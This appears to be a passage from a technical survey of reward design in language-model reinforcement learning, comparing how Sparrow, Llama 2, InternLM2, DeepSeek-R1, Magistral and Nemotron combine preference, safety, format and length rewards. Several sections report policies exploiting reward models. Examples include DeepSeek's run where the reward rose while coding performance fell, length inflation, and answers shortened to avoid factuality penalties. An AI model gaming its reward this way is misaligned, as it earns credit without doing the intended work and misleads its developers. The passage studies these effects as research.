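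Glaese and colleagues tested what the rule reward contributed to their model, Sparrow. With training on the preference reward alone, people chose the model's responses much more often than those of a prompted baseline, but rule violations also increased when testers tried to provoke them. Adding the rule reward lowered the violation rate, as did adding adversarial questions to the training data. Doing both lowered it most, and people still preferred the model to the baseline. The final version of Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these adversarial conversations. The results support adding a rule reward, but they don't show whether summing the two rewards works better than combining them in other ways.

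### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used one learned model for safety and another for helpfulness, but gave each response only one of the two scores:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpful}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A response below the threshold gets no credit for being helpful, so helpfulness cannot compensate for the violation. Meta reports that on its safety test set, 89% of the responses flagged at the threshold of 0.15 were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of the unsafe responses were flagged (recall). On prompts without a tag, the unsafe responses it missed would get their full helpfulness score.

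After choosing a score, Meta's team converted it from a probability to log-odds and then normalised it, to make training more stable and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. Sparrow's developers instead normalised the scores before combining them.

An unsafe response can get a higher reward than a safe one, so the switch is not a hard filter. For example, an unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 has log-odds of −1.8, while a safe response to an ordinary prompt has log-odds of −2.9 if its helpfulness score is 0.05.

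On tagged prompts, helpfulness does not affect the reward. If a developer applied the same rule to requests for JSON, with a parser in place of the safety model, a complete object and an empty one would get equal rewards because both are valid. A learned safety score can at least reflect how safe a response is.

### InternLM2's single conditioned model

A team led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained just one reward model, partly because using several makes training slower and more expensive (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *InternLM2 Technical Report*). The team used up to 2.4 million comparisons from areas such as dialogue, mathematics, code and formatted output. Each area had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. During reinforcement learning, the team added the matching system prompt to each response before scoring it.

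This approach doesn't require developers to weight separate rewards against each other, because the comparisons determine how much each quality matters. As with other methods that put rules into a preference model, making the formatting stricter requires new comparisons and retraining.

When training the reward model, Cai and colleagues added a penalty to keep each score $s$ between −5 and 5:

$$-\big[\log(s+5)+\log(5-s)\big]$$

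The developers added the penalty to avoid retuning the reinforcement learning each time a new reward model had a different range of scores. The penalty also gives the scale a preferred zero point, which matters when rewards are combined. Comparisons alone do not determine where zero lies, but for two responses with a given difference in score, the penalty is lowest when the scores are equally far above and below zero. If all scores stayed within the intended range, a constraint weight above 10 would also prevent a high preference score from making up for a broken constraint. However, the penalty applies only while the reward model is being trained, so an unusual new response could still score outside the range.

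The team expected the policy to exploit the reward model and planned three rounds of training to deal with this. After each round, they looked for exploits and built comparisons between responses from early and late in that round. They report that 20 to 100 such comparisons were enough to largely prevent a particular exploit. Having professional annotators compare responses from different stages of training led to more general improvements but took much longer.

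### DeepSeek-R1's late preference reward

DeepSeek first trained a trial model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, code and logic. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of a correctness reward and a format reward. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between fixed tags. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit such models in large training runs. Retraining the reward models would also have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

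R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the target language. A second stage of reinforcement learning then introduced general prompts and learned reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the total as a single sum, but the parts apply to different prompts:

| Type of prompt | Main reward | Added to it |
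|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, code and logic | Correctness, checked by rules | Format and language consistency |
| General, from the helpfulness data | Helpfulness model | Format and language consistency |
| General, from the safety data | Safety model | Format and language consistency |

Correctness and the helpfulness score therefore never conflict on the same response. The preference score has to be balanced only against the rewards for format and language consistency, and the format reward covers the reasoning tags, not a format the user requests. If a user asks for nothing but JSON, the rewards in this table encourage that only to the extent that the helpfulness model scores it higher.

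The second stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek says that longer training on the preference reward may lead the policy to exploit it, and shows a run in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming competitions, fell. This run does not show whether people liked the responses less, or that 400 steps was the best point to stop.

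The final stage improved compliance, raising the IFEval score from 78.1% to 83.3%. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 also rose, from 62.1% to 87.6%. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade, preference training had lowered IFEval scores by 14 to 21 points. DeepSeek links its improvement to instruction-following data in the last supervised and reinforcement-learning stages. The two projects used different models, data and rewards, so comparing them does not establish how much the short preference phase helped.

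DeepSeek tested the language reward on the 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually worsened during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores remained similar with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek kept the reward because people find text in one language easier to read.

Published reward weights are also hard to interpret or reuse without knowing how often the developers replaced the reference policy. In the first stage, DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, and the second stage kept most of the same settings. Each replacement lets the policy move further from where it started. If training reached the optimum each time, two rounds with the same rewards would have the same effect as one round with half the KL coefficient. In the JSON example, a constraint weight of 2 gives 45% compliance after one round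 and 68% after two.

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the model's structured output was worse than that of existing models. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version because it thought a training environment for structured output would be easy to build.

### Rule checks before and after preference training

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an environment of this kind, which NVIDIA built to train an open model released in December 2025. NVIDIA used a larger model to generate pairs of JSON schemas and documents, then turned them into training prompts. It trained the open model to follow these schemas alongside mathematics, programming and science questions. Training on all the environments at once gave stable improvements, whereas training on one at a time often damaged other skills beyond recovery.

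NVIDIA used these checkable rewards in two stages, one before preference training and one after. The second stage could restore any compliance that preference training removed. The results from Nemotron-Cascade make this benefit plausible, but testing it directly would require a run without the last stage. Ending with checks also risks lowering general quality. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training on checks alone had this effect, though their prompts covered only output constraints, while NVIDIA's covered many kinds of task.

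NVIDIA also used both a program and a judge model to filter supervised examples. The program first removed conversations in which any turn broke an instruction. The judge then removed responses that followed the instructions only trivially or superficially, which protects against responses like the empty JSON object before reinforcement learning begins.

### Checking the format before the answer

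Mistral scores mathematics and programming responses on format, correctness, length and language consistency. According to *Magistral* (2025), a response must begin with its reasoning inside a single pair of tags. It must then give a boxed answer to a mathematics problem or at least one code block for a programming problem. A response that breaks any of these format rules gets 0 and is not graded further. One that passes gets 0.1, and the system then checks its answer.

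Under these rules, a wrong answer in the right format earns more than a correct answer in the wrong format, before any adjustment for length or language. After their GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues recommended the opposite arrangement, in which the easier reward depends on the harder one. Mistral's practical reason for its choice is that the format makes it easier for a program to extract the answer. The exact value of 0.1 may matter less than it seems, because basic GRPO cancels the size of the bonus in any group where only the format varies.

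Research teams with smaller models have combined similar format rules with judge models. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), which trains models for social interaction, gives −2 to any response in the wrong format. For responses in the correct format, it multiplies a judge's score by a length factor, both between 0 and 1. With these ranges, every valid response scores higher than any invalid one, and the length factor never penalises brevity.

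*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses a similar rule when training models to make only claims that the evidence supports. A response gets a fixed penalty, without a call to the judge, if it doesn't mark the end of its reasoning or if its answer is too short to judge. The length check addressed a failure in early runs that rewarded only factuality. Responses became much shorter within a few training steps, because the safest way to avoid unsupported sentences was to write fewer sentences.

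### Controlling length

A preference reward, by contrast, usually makes responses longer. In their study of length inflation, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a preference reward with ordinary GRPO, and its average response on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When they multiplied the reward by their length factor, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the Arena-Hard score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Response length increased at first, then fell once performance had stabilised.

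The developers of the large models dealt with response length in several ways. Sparrow's reward subtracted a small penalty for every token. DeepSeek tried to remove length bias from its helpfulness model by using comparisons in which the preferred and rejected responses were similar in length overall. NVIDIA found that responses grew longer during preference training for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, so it adjusted each response's reward based on its length relative to its group, with the adjustments averaging zero within the group. NVIDIA also added a conciseness bonus that only responses of sufficient quality can receive. This bonus is similar to the conditioned length reward that worked best in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

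*Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* added a length factor because early models wrote longer answers without improving their strategy, and the text accumulated over a conversation. Length factors have a drawback when the information in the response matters more to the user than the judge's score. A model that writes JSON may need a long response to fill a schema with many required fields, and a fixed target length would penalise it.

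### How developers set the weights

The large-model reports differ in almost every part of the reward design:

| System | Merging rule | How the scores share a scale | Weights, thresholds and schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | Weighted sum for training, product for choosing among responses | Running mean and standard deviation for each score | Preference and average rule score weighted equally, with a large format penalty |
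| Llama 2 | Switch between safety and helpfulness | Log-odds, then normalisation of the chosen score | Safety threshold of 0.15 |
| InternLM2 | One reward model with different system prompts | Penalty that keeps scores between −5 and 5 | Balance learned from comparisons, with three rounds of repairs |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Weighted sum, with the main reward depending on the prompt | GRPO normalises the total within each group | Equal weights for correctness and format, preference reward in the last 400 of 1,700 steps |
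| Magistral | Grading only if the format is valid | Fixed points | 0 for invalid format, 0.1 for valid format |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Separate stages for checks and preferences | Length adjustments average zero within each group | Checks before and after preference training |

No rule in the table uses a learned multiplier or fits its weights to ranked examples, as Mu and colleagues did at OpenAI. The developers don't explain why, but some of their methods make precise weights less important. DeepSeek and Meta choose the main reward by type of prompt, and NVIDIA separates the rewards by stage, so two rewards compete on fewer responses. These methods don't help much when a user asks for JSON only, because the same response needs both good content and an exact format.

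Most published experiments keep the same rewards throughout a run and change the formula or the weights, so they provide little evidence about the training schedule, which is developers' most common tool. Developers deciding whether to put preference training before or after JSON training, or how long it should last, have to rely mainly on reports that each describe a single sequence.

*Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper from a smaller research project, gives an unusually clear account of choosing weights. It trains a model to answer in the right language from English documents, with separate rewards for language, use of evidence and a judge's verdict, each between 0 and 1. The team started with a weight of 1 for each reward, then lowered the language weight to 0.5 because the language reward could otherwise dominate early training and make the model use the evidence less. The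 team used these weights in all its experiments.

Even this account does not explicitly state the full balance between the rewards. The language component also includes an unweighted length score, which is 1 for answers of up to 3,500 characters and falls to 0 at 13,500. Length can change the total by up to 1 point, twice as much as language can. Its actual influence depends on how many answers exceed 3,500 characters.

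None of the merging rules in the table includes a separate reward for abstaining. The closest case is *From Refuse to Richness*, where the factuality reward made short answers safer, much as a penalty for wrong answers favours "I don't know". Training with the factuality reward alone improved the models' use of evidence fastest, but on Qwen3-4B, coverage of what each prompt asked for did not rise above its starting level. Adding a reward for coverage slowed the improvement in factuality and kept coverage closer to that level.
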